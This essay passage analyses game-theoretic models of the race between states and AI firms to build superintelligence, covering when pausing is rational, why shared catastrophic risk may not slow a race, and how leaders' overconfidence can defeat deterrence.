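Hendrycks and Khoja concede a good deal with this reply. If a racer continues more slowly, or with its plans exposed, the threat has not deterred it. In Snyder's terms, other states have moved from deterrence to defence, and their gain depends on how they use the extra time and knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja mention only "sober next steps" against a rival that ignores every warning. They doubt that such a rival exists, and if they are right, the concession matters little. But the objection was about this kind of rival, and against it they offer a way to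 gain time.

### When pausing is in a state's own interest

The inequality takes the value of racing as given. It comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states that each choose whether to race for ASI or pause, and in which neither state makes threats. Roussel and colleagues argue that a state would sometimes keep to a moratorium on ASI out of self-interest, provided it thought an uncontrolled ASI would be harmful enough. Critics of a moratorium say that any state would have an incentive to break it.

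A state that pauses takes every precaution but can still win, only more slowly. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster on this scale. They express it as a safety level, s, of 0.85, compared with 1 for a state that pauses. The outcome also depends on four other quantities:

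- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, falls on both states. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about what it takes to build ASI. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability guarantees victory.

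If both states make the same choice, a leader ahead by Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 percent when the two are level. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a speed gain, B, equal to (1 − s)/σ. If σ is 0.2 and s is 0.85, B is 0.75, which raises the chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent for a state that is level with its rival.

Suppose the states are level and W is 1, so that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer can expect 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 as long as C is below 0.76. A state will therefore pause when its rival pauses only if the loss from a catastrophe would be at least 0.76 times the value of the prize.

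Pausing alone is harder to justify. It reduces the state's chance of winning from 50 to 32 percent, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 10 percent, because the rival is still racing and now usually wins. It is worthwhile only if C is at least 2.16. More generally, let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. It will pause alongside a pausing rival if

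C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))L / (1 − s) − 1

and it will pause alone if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)L / (1 − s) − 1

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to describe four strategic "worlds". When the states are level, a C below 0.76 puts them in the world of Preemption, where both race even if they accept that the race will probably end in ruin. Between 0.76 and 2.16 they are in the world of Trust, where each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 2.16 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

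The remaining world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose C is 1 and the leader's advantage gives it a 73 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader will then pause whatever its rival does, and the laggard will race because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people who are behind in a race choose unsafe development. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development over a series of rounds, and each unsafe choice increased their own risk of a setback. A taste for risk only partly explained the unsafe choices; fear of falling behind, early momentum and reactions to the opponent also contributed. But participants who chose unsafe development endangered only themselves, so the experiment can't show how people would behave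 if their choices endangered everyone.

A leading state that expects to finish first even if it pauses has little reason to hurry, so confidence does not always make a state harder to restrain. In the inequality, its lead increases r as well as v. Confidence is dangerous mainly when a state thinks it would lose its lead by pausing.

The thresholds depend on the other assumptions. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the prize, level states will pause together when C is at least 0.23, and either will pause alone when C is at least 1.22. If the winner takes the whole prize and σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the faster state is more likely to win, and the two thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.9.

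### A racer who thinks the danger is small

A convinced racer may think that its chance of causing a catastrophe is much lower than 15 percent. Lowering the risk in Roussel and colleagues' original model has only a modest effect. If the risk is 5 percent, states that are level in the race will pause together when C is at least 1.21, and if the risk is 1 percent, they will do so when C is at least 1.44. The effect is small because s determines both the risk of racing and the speed gained, so a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. This makes sense if skipping precautions is the only way to go faster, but a convinced racer thinks it can go at full speed and keep control.

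The table below represents this belief by separating risk from speed. It keeps the speed gain at 0.75 while the believed risk falls, for states that are level in a winner-takes-all race. Roussel and colleagues did not make this calculation, which extends the model.

| Believed risk of racing, for either state | C needed to pause alongside a pausing rival | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
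| 5% | about 4.3 | about 9.6 |
| 1% | about 25 | about 54 |

An actor that puts the risk at 1 percent will join a pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be about 25 times as bad as victory would be good. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might well think so, but a leader concerned mainly with one country might not. An actor can be hard to restrain without having unusual beliefs. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts often put the risk of human extinction at around 5 percent, although they think other catastrophes make the total risk higher.

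A leader can also race without believing racing is safe. To a leader who takes the slogan "Better dead than Red" literally, a catastrophe would be no worse than defeat, so C equals 0. With the speed gain still at 0.75, this leader would race against a pausing rival if the risk were below 26 percent, and against a racing rival if it were below 36 percent. Hendrycks and his co-authors feared this gamble, and the leader would be taking it with a correct view of the odds.

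Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. They cite researchers' open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to being in states' interests than people commonly assume. This evidence mostly shows whether people are worried, and it is weak evidence of whether the leaders of an AI project think that they themselves would lose control. If they put that chance at 1 percent, C would have to rise a great deal. Rendall and colleagues also note that the Trump administration is moving in the opposite direction and is determined to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

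### What the model leaves out

The model includes no threats, so it can't show directly whether one would deter a convinced racer, but its values can be put into the inequality. Suppose an actor is level with a pausing rival, puts the risk of racing at 1 percent, and thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good. Racing is worth 0.67 to it and pausing 0.5. If sabotage would mean losing the race, z is 0, and m has to reach only 25 percent to deter the actor, without any further penalty. If the actor instead expects its rival to break the pause and win, pausing is also worth 0, and only certain sabotage will deter it. The actor is equally confident of controlling the technology in both cases, but in the second it doesn't trust its rival to keep the pause.

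Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Each state chooses only once, whereas a real race would give it many chances to reconsider. The model includes only two states, and adding more would probably make pausing less attractive. It treats each state as a single rational actor, although a governing party that faces an election may want something different from what is best for the country. The race also ends as soon as one state builds ASI. In reality, the loser might go on to build its own, which would create a further risk of losing control.

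They also suspect that states unsure who was ahead would be more willing to pause. Arnold feared that this uncertainty would instead provoke sabotage. Both could be right, because states in the model can't attack each other, so it doesn't test Arnold's concern. A government that doesn't know where it stands may be less eager to race but also more tempted to attack a rival.

Roussel and colleagues treat the severity of a catastrophe as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs to future work, so the two states in their model can't disagree about the danger. For a state convinced it can win, this is the most important omission. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make a similar assumption in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries with the same information and the same view of the benefits and dangers choose between a baseline pace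 and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of getting it first. They expect the incentives to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of "common knowledge of the global risks". Countries won't have that common knowledge if one of them thinks that it alone can build AGI safely.

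The extended version of Roussel and colleagues' model shows how much such a disagreement could matter. Suppose a state thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent from its own race and 15 percent from its rival's. If the rival is racing, the state won't pause however high C is, because pausing would make the more dangerous racer more likely to win. Expecting a worse catastrophe therefore gives the state more reason to race.

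## Why a danger shared by everyone may not slow a race

A government may race because it expects to control what it builds, or because it thinks its rival would be more reckless. David Tan, a finance scholar, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it may race even if it believes neither. An AI catastrophe would harm a country that stayed out of the race as badly as the country that caused it. Staying out therefore gives no protection, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not give any country more reason to stay out.

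If Tan is right, every leader involved could believe the warnings about the danger and still act no differently. In a version of the argument written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan's model has two players, each of whom can deploy AGI. The game ends when one of them does. That player is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of a working AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the probability that it turns out to be safe. If it isn't safe, each player loses D. S is the share of the benefits that goes to the follower. The leader expects

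(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower expects

SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain (1 − π)D, the expected loss from a catastrophe. A player deploys when leading is worth more than following, and subtracting one line from the other removes that term. As long as S is below one half, the value at which a player deploys is

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in it. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

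Suppose I is 1, S is 0 and π is 0.5. A player will deploy once AGI is worth 2, whether D is 10 or 100. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to be more than

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This comes to 12 if D is 10, and 102 if D is 100. Between V_P and V_S, a player deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if AGI had never existed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Its width, V_S − V_P, is 10 in the milder case and 100 in the other, so a worse catastrophe makes the region wider. (The paper's Proposition 3 subtracts in the opposite order, which gets the sign wrong but doesn't affect the argument.)

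If V is 5 and D is 10, the leader can expect −3.5 and the follower −5. If D rises to 100, they can expect −48.5 and −50. Leading is better by 1.5 in both cases. Both players would much rather have no AGI, which is worth 0, but Tan doesn't give them that option.

The probability of a catastrophe still matters a little, because an AGI that goes wrong earns its maker nothing. If π were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the deployment threshold would be 10 instead of 2. So even Tan's players would put some effort into safety, but only as much as they need to collect the prize.

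A penalty that falls on the leader alone doesn't cancel out. If deploying AGI also exposed the leader to sabotage with an expected loss of 5, the threshold would rise from 2 to 12. Tan's remedies, which include making developers put up money they could forfeit, rely partly on the same principle. His argument therefore gives reason to doubt that fear of AI alone will restrain a race, but it doesn't rule out deterring particular developers with threats aimed at them.

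*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains, much as Tan does, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. But below the critical number, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms, so this kind of race depends on how many firms are competing.

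### Believing oneself the safer developer

The catastrophe term cancels exactly only if both players would deploy equally safe systems. Tan also considers a player who thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, which he calls the "saviour premium":

D(π_self − π_rival)

If the winner takes everything, the deployment threshold becomes

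(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Suppose a player puts π at 0.6 for itself and 0.5 for its rival, and D is 10. The threshold falls to zero, so the player would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it, because spending 1 on deployment reduces its expected catastrophe loss from 5 to 4. If D were 100, it would spend up to 10.

In this case, a bigger potential catastrophe speeds up the race. Those most worried about AI have the most reason to hurry if they also think they are the most careful. Both players can believe they are the more careful one, but at most one of them can be right.

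The premium also works in reverse. If a player puts π at 0.5 for itself and 0.6 for its rival, its threshold is 4 when D is 10 and 22 when D is 100. A developer that learned its rival's safety work was better would therefore have a reason to hold back, and that reason would grow with the danger. This case, which Tan doesn't explore, suggests that comparing developers' safety records might slow a race more than general warnings would, though the comparison would also encourage whichever developer came out ahead.

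A player who thinks itself safer does not always gain by hurrying, either. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research. If rushing reduced the player's own π from 0.6 to 0.5, the premium would disappear and the threshold would go back up to 2.

### Why the same reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear war

Nuclear war would also be a catastrophe for both sides, yet fear of it seems to deter them. Tan attributes the difference to what happens when a state waits. If neither nuclear power attacks, both survive, so waiting has a payoff of 0. But an AI developer that waits still expects to lose (1 − π)D, because its rival deploys instead.

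D is now the damage from retaliation, and it stays in the calculation because nothing cancels it. Tan's threshold for a first strike has the same form as V_S, so with the same numbers it rises from 12 to 102 as D rises from 10 to 100. A nuclear power attacks only when attacking is worthwhile in itself, so the nuclear case has no suicide region.

But Tan also assumes that a nuclear rival waits while an AI rival goes ahead. He has reason to, since fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear rival and nothing similar would restrain one on the verge of AGI. Even so, much of the contrast between the two cases depends on this assumption. A government that was certain of a nuclear attack tomorrow could no longer count on surviving by waiting, and fear of nuclear war would give it much less reason not to strike first.

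The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* treats the two cases as closely related. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. The post argues that a nuclear standoff is different. In its example, each side gets 0 if neither attacks and −4 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets −2 because the enemy retaliates, and the other side gets −5. Each side therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

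### What changes if the rival might hold back

Tan's result can be tested by letting the rival's behaviour vary. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the player holds back, and suppose that otherwise nobody ever deploys. If the winner takes everything, the threshold becomes

(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

Tan does not make this calculation, which extends his model. The table keeps I at 1 and π at 0.5.

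| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if D is 10 | Threshold if D is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 |

The catastrophe cancels out completely only in the top row. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the rival would hold back too, a tenfold increase in D makes the threshold four times as high. For a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, a very small chance that the rival would hold back might be enough to raise the threshold substantially.

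Holding back could also help the player if the rival only delayed AGI rather than giving it up for good. Suppose the rival would then feel safe enough to take another year, and a year of safety research would cut the risk by a tenth, from 50 to 45 percent. The player's threshold would again be 3 if D is 10 and 12 if D is 100. Tan's players never get this benefit, because he compares leading with following at a single moment, when both would deploy at the same level of safety.

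If the rival is sure to hold back, Tan's model leads to much the same result as *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. In that post's model, two countries can keep to a mutual pause without enforcement if the probability of doom is above W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the probability has to be above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose the race, because nobody loses if both countries pause. That would matter if the pause were only a slower race, as it is in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

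### Restraint and racing can both be stable

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues contains Tan's cancellation but leaves a way out of it. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of still finishing first. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk of catastrophe. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. A country can then expect the following:

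| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 6 | 4.4 − c |
| Accelerate | 7.6 − c | 6 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c appears in both rows and cancels, so accelerating is better by 1.6 however large c is. If the rival keeps to the baseline, only a country that accelerates brings c into existence, and it will hold back if c is more than 1.6. In general, mutual restraint is stable when

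(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

Below that level, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, neither wants to accelerate first. But mutual acceleration is stable at every value of c. A greater danger makes an agreement easier to keep, but it can't get two countries out of a race while each expects the other to continue.

Tan attributes the difference between the two models to timing. He says Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not yet started racing, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This describes his assumption accurately but does little to justify it. A rival may be accelerating only because it expects the other side to do so, and might stop if that expectation changed.

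Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. This income can make restraint fail even when c is well above the 1.6 needed before. Suppose c is 3 and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.2 in every round until AGI arrives. If each country must choose one pace and stick to it, restraint is stable only if AGI has at least a one-in-eight chance of arriving in each round. If the chance seems lower than that, the extra income outweighs the danger.

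### Whether one developer's caution makes everyone safer

Tan's players choose only whether to deploy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which competing teams choose their level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

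Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. It is 0 if the team doesn't mind at all and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if the result is 1 or more. With two teams, a μ of 0.5 and an e of 1, s is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent.

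Now suppose a worse disaster doubles the gap in value between success and disaster, while beating the other team is worth the same as before. Because e, the model's measure of enmity, is relative to that gap, it falls to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If the gap doubles again, both teams choose complete safety. This follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formula, although they fix the value of a disaster at zero and don't discuss it. It is the opposite of Tan's result.

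In their model, cutting corners can let a team overtake a rival that would have taken almost the same risk. The chance of disaster is then about the same whichever team wins, so it doesn't affect the team's choice, just as it doesn't for Tan. But if the team would have won anyway, cutting corners only adds risk. Teams are therefore more careful when the disaster would be worse.

Teams may still not be careful enough. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent once each learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. It doesn't fall back when each team can also see the other's capability.

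A developer's restraint also matters if a second dangerous project would add to the danger from the first. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers two developers deciding whether to begin intelligence recursion. Each gains 1 by starting, and a single recursion causes expected damage of r to each of them. Suppose r is 1.5 and one developer has already started. If the damage from two recursions adds up, the other developer gets −2 by joining and −1.5 by staying out, so it should stay out. If the second recursion adds no danger, the other developer gets −0.5 by joining, so it should join.

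Conitzer compares the second case to two people sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is lighting candles anyway, the other might as well light some too. He thinks the truth probably lies between the two cases. With r at 1.5, the second developer should stay out if its project would add more than two-thirds as much expected damage as the first. It might add that much if each project could go wrong through its own mistakes. If all developers use similar methods with the same hidden flaw, a second project would add very little expected damage, and Tan's argument would be much stronger.

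### Holding back against a rival who never slows down

A developer's restraint can reduce the danger even if its rival keeps racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firm behind adds no risk until it catches up, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer for a while.

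If the risk is low, restraint can't last, because either firm would gain by abandoning it. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race forever or slow to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would do better to pause at least briefly, even against a rival that never pauses. In one example, where safety research advances at 90 percent of the firms' top speed, the boundaries between low, intermediate and high risk are roughly a 10 percent and an 18 percent chance of disaster per unit of time.

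The danger becomes irrelevant only if a rival is determined to race and is close enough behind that a pause would gain almost no time. This may describe the last stage of a close race, which is the setting of Tan's model. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a leader whose capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle will keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

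Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay before a rival responds is short. In a separate model in *Racing to Ruin*, the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), find that every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Better monitoring can do harm at first because it tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

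These models differ in whether they assume a developer can make a catastrophe less likely by holding back. Tan assumes it can't, because its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system instead. In the other models it sometimes can, because the rival may stop too, because the developer's own carelessness or project adds to the danger, or because a pause gives safety research time to catch up.

There is some evidence that rivals' plans are less fixed than Tan assumes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing companies, soon voiced their support. But they can easily voice support without slowing down, and a developer that doubts its rivals mean it will behave like one of Tan's players. More evidence of how bad a catastrophe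 would be won't change that developer's mind. It needs a reason to think that its rivals would stop, or at least that they are far enough behind for it to pause.

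## Who believes the race can be won, and how the belief survives warnings

A developer may refuse to pause because it believes that its rivals won't pause, that it will win, or that it can keep control of what it builds. These beliefs can be wrong, and clear warnings don't always correct them. Political scientists have studied governments that defied credible threats because they expected to succeed or couldn't bear to hold back, and this work suggests how an actor determined to race might reason. The evidence on whether anyone reasons this way about superintelligence is mostly what governments and companies have said and done since 2024.

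### How leaders misread a threat

A threat works through the punishment its target expects, which may differ from the one the threatener intends. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that governments rarely try to consider how an adversary sees their actions, because they assume their intentions are clear. In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt warned the factions fighting in Cuba that he would send troops if they raided American property. Each faction thought American troops would help its side, so both began harassing Americans.

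American officials in the 1960s took great care to make their threats against North Vietnam credible. But North Vietnam valued reunification so highly that it preferred fighting the threatened war to backing down, and more credible threats couldn't have changed that. A government that thought losing the race to superintelligence would be unbearable might respond the same way to threats of sabotage.

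Other errors make leaders too sure of success. When psychologists asked people for a range they were 90 percent certain contained the answer to a factual question, the range contained it only 75 percent of the time. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that it will reach superintelligence first, and 90 percent sure that it could then control it. It would put its chance of doing both at 81 percent, but if it is as overconfident as the people in the experiments, the true chance is about 56 percent. Jervis finds the laboratory evidence solid and the evidence from foreign policy much weaker, so nobody knows how large the error would be in a real government.

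People also fit new information to what they already believe. Jervis thinks this is probably the most pervasive error, though he doesn't consider it foolish in itself. Scientists would get nowhere if they dropped a theory at every odd result, and leaders who turn out to be right also ignore facts that don't fit. But the habit makes warnings less useful. If an AI model breaks its rules, an engineer who expects to control superintelligence may see a fault to fix in the next version, while a sceptical colleague may see proof that nobody is in control.

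People also tend to think that the policy they favour is better in every way. Supporters of a ban on nuclear tests thought that testing was a serious health hazard, it had little military value, and a treaty would lead to more arms control. Opponents disagreed on all three, although the size of the health hazard has no bearing on the military value. An official who wants to race because he fears China may likewise come to think that ASI will be easy to control. The beliefs that make up confidence in winning are logically separate, but one person may well hold several, and correcting one would then leave the others to justify the same policy.

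Subtle threats are unreliable. In 1965 John McNaughton, an American defence official, wanted to send airborne troops to Vietnam instead of Marines because the Marines would bring tanks, and North Vietnam might conclude that the Americans meant to stay. Jervis thinks adversaries often miss such distinctions. The lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder depend on distinctions at least as fine, since a developer has to recognise a spoiled training run as a warning and infer that worse will follow.

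### Japan in 1941

In July and August 1941 the United States and other Western powers froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, hoping to moderate its policies. Japan's leaders feared that without oil they would have to abandon their long war in China and would end up at the mercy of their opponents. They also thought the military balance would never again be as favourable to them.

Japan's leaders knew that the United States had a stronger navy and a vastly larger economy, and they had no doubt that it would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor. The American threat was therefore credible, but it failed to deter them because many of them misjudged what kind of war would follow. They thought the United States had too little at stake for an all-out effort, and expected it to fight a limited war, fail to win and agree to a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Instead, the attack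 enraged the American public, and the United States fought until Japan surrendered.

Jervis suspects that the Japanese leaders believed in a limited war partly because they needed to. Giving in to American demands was intolerable to them and an unlimited war would have been hopeless, so only a limited war offered a way out. He quotes the political scientist Robert Scalapino, who found that their planning became desperate and pushed aside the question of whether Japan could win. Psychologists call this defensive avoidance, refusing to take in information that is too threatening. Jervis also cites Richard Ned Lebow's research on India before its 1962 war with China, the United States in Korea in the autumn of 1950, and the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis. In each case the government was so preoccupied with what it would lose by holding back that it didn't see how painful its adversary's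 response would be.

The oil embargo was a penalty meant to restrain Japan, but it helped bring on the war. Pressure can make an attack more likely. Suppose a government values a successful war at 1 and defeat at 0, and its real chance of success is 20 percent, so that attacking is worth 0.2. If it judges its chances correctly, it will hold back when holding back is worth 0.3, but attack if an embargo cuts that value to 0.1. If the pressure also leads it to put its chance of success at 60 percent, it will attack even when holding back is worth 0.5.

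In Jervis's view, President Franklin Roosevelt might have done better to stress that Americans traditionally fought only unlimited wars. But it is hard for a state to prove in advance how it will behave several years into a war. A state threatening to sabotage AI projects would face a similar problem. A developer might fully expect a first cyberattack but keep racing because it thought its rival would stop there.

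### Egypt's gamble in 1973

Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 suggests that a government can defy a threat without misjudging it badly. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since 1967. Egyptian leaders thought their forces were weaker than Israel's and expected a major response and significant losses. But they thought Israel would only get stronger, and that better relations between the superpowers would soon make an attack impossible. They also faced a growing crisis at home, which they believed only a military success could end. They planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a limited area and secure an international ceasefire before Israel could drive them back.

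In 1969 Egypt's leaders had been much more wishful. They started a war of attrition along the Suez Canal, believing that they could inflict heavy casualties and that Israel would not escalate for fear of suffering more. Israel responded by bombing targets deep inside Egypt.

Egypt's decision to go to war in 1973 can be defended as a reasonable gamble. If holding back means steady decline, taking a poor chance of success may be the best option. Jervis accepts that a leader can be justified in making a challenge they know will probably fail if the consequences of giving way are bad enough. Egypt came close to disaster in the war, but it recovered the Sinai under its 1979 peace treaty with Israel.

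The two kinds of challenger call for different treatment. A gambler who knows the odds will respond if they get worse or if holding back becomes more attractive, but a leader who has talked himself into confidence may not notice the change. One sign of such self-persuasion is that his estimate of success rises as the consequences of holding back get worse, since needing to win doesn't make winning more likely. For example, it would be suspicious if an AI developer became more optimistic about controlling ASI each time a rival caught up, without any advance in safety research.

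Confidence can also come from how leaders choose their advisers. President Anwar Sadat repeatedly replaced his commanders until he found generals who were sure they could work around Israel's strength in aircraft and tanks. AI companies could unintentionally get the same result if researchers who think the work is too dangerous resign. Across a whole industry, the least cautious developer may decide for everyone whether to proceed, a problem that Rendall and colleagues mention as the "unilateralist's curse". If each of ten developers independently has a 10 percent chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent.

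Research of this kind can't show how often deterrence fails, because it concentrates on failures. Successes are much harder to identify, since a threat that works may leave no visible trace. The analogy with AI is also imperfect, because Japan and Egypt had to fear defeat but victory itself posed no danger to them. A government racing to superintelligence also has to be confident that winning would be safe.

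### What American officials have said about winning

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and says it is pursuing "global AI dominance". Rendall and colleagues see these as signs of a wider American conviction that a race with China has already begun.

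Hendrycks and colleagues consider the commission's plan a mistake because it ignores how China would see it. Satellites could easily observe such a project, and an attack could cripple it. China would have no reason to wait until the United States was strong enough to dictate terms or lost control of what it was building. If they are right, the commission made the error that Jervis describes by not considering how its plan would look to an adversary.

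On September 13, 2026, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He allowed for some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from the next day, whose headline had him saying that reining in AI took only a smart president.

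Later that month Trump added that he believed there would be no second place in the race, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位 在这一领域只会有赢家和输家* (2026). Taken at face value, his remarks show that he is confident the United States will arrive first and can manage the technology, and that he believes losing would leave the country with nothing. They don't show how he would respond to a threat of sabotage.

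They are also vague about what winning would mean. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, count five different AI races between the United States and China. A politician who wants to win "AI" may be thinking of exports, jobs or weapons, and may have no view about superintelligence. The commission did name AGI, but it can only make recommendations. The public record therefore shows that the president is determined to stay ahead in AI and dismisses many of the warnings about it, but it is much weaker evidence that he has weighed the risk of losing control of ASI and accepted it.

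### Company leaders who warn of disaster and keep building

Some people want to race because they take the danger seriously. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead during an intelligence explosion and use the time to work on safety. It could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime. His argument assumes that a healthy lead would leave enough time to make superintelligence safe, not that it is already safe.

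Rendall and colleagues question several of his assumptions. China would have to let the United States finish without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it at an acceptable cost. American leaders would also have to care about safety once they had won, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether an ASI would have the right goals.

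Amodei's plan needs a long lead. He wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. If that took five years, a 12-month lead would cover a fifth of the time.

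Amodei is the clearest example of a developer who warns of catastrophe and continues to build. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause "civilization-level damage" without quick, intelligent intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He described the coming transition as "both turbulent and inevitable".

In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he works on AI at all. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In a world with many capable developers, how each of them builds AI therefore matters a great deal.

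A careful developer has good reason to stay in the field if careless ones would otherwise have it to themselves. But every developer can think itself the careful one, and Tan's model shows how that belief can speed up a race. Calling superintelligence "inevitable" may have a similar effect. Jervis (1988) describes leaders who, late in a deep conflict, come to see war as inevitable and therefore see striking first as the only way to limit the destruction. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming can conclude by the same reasoning that building it first is the cautious choice.

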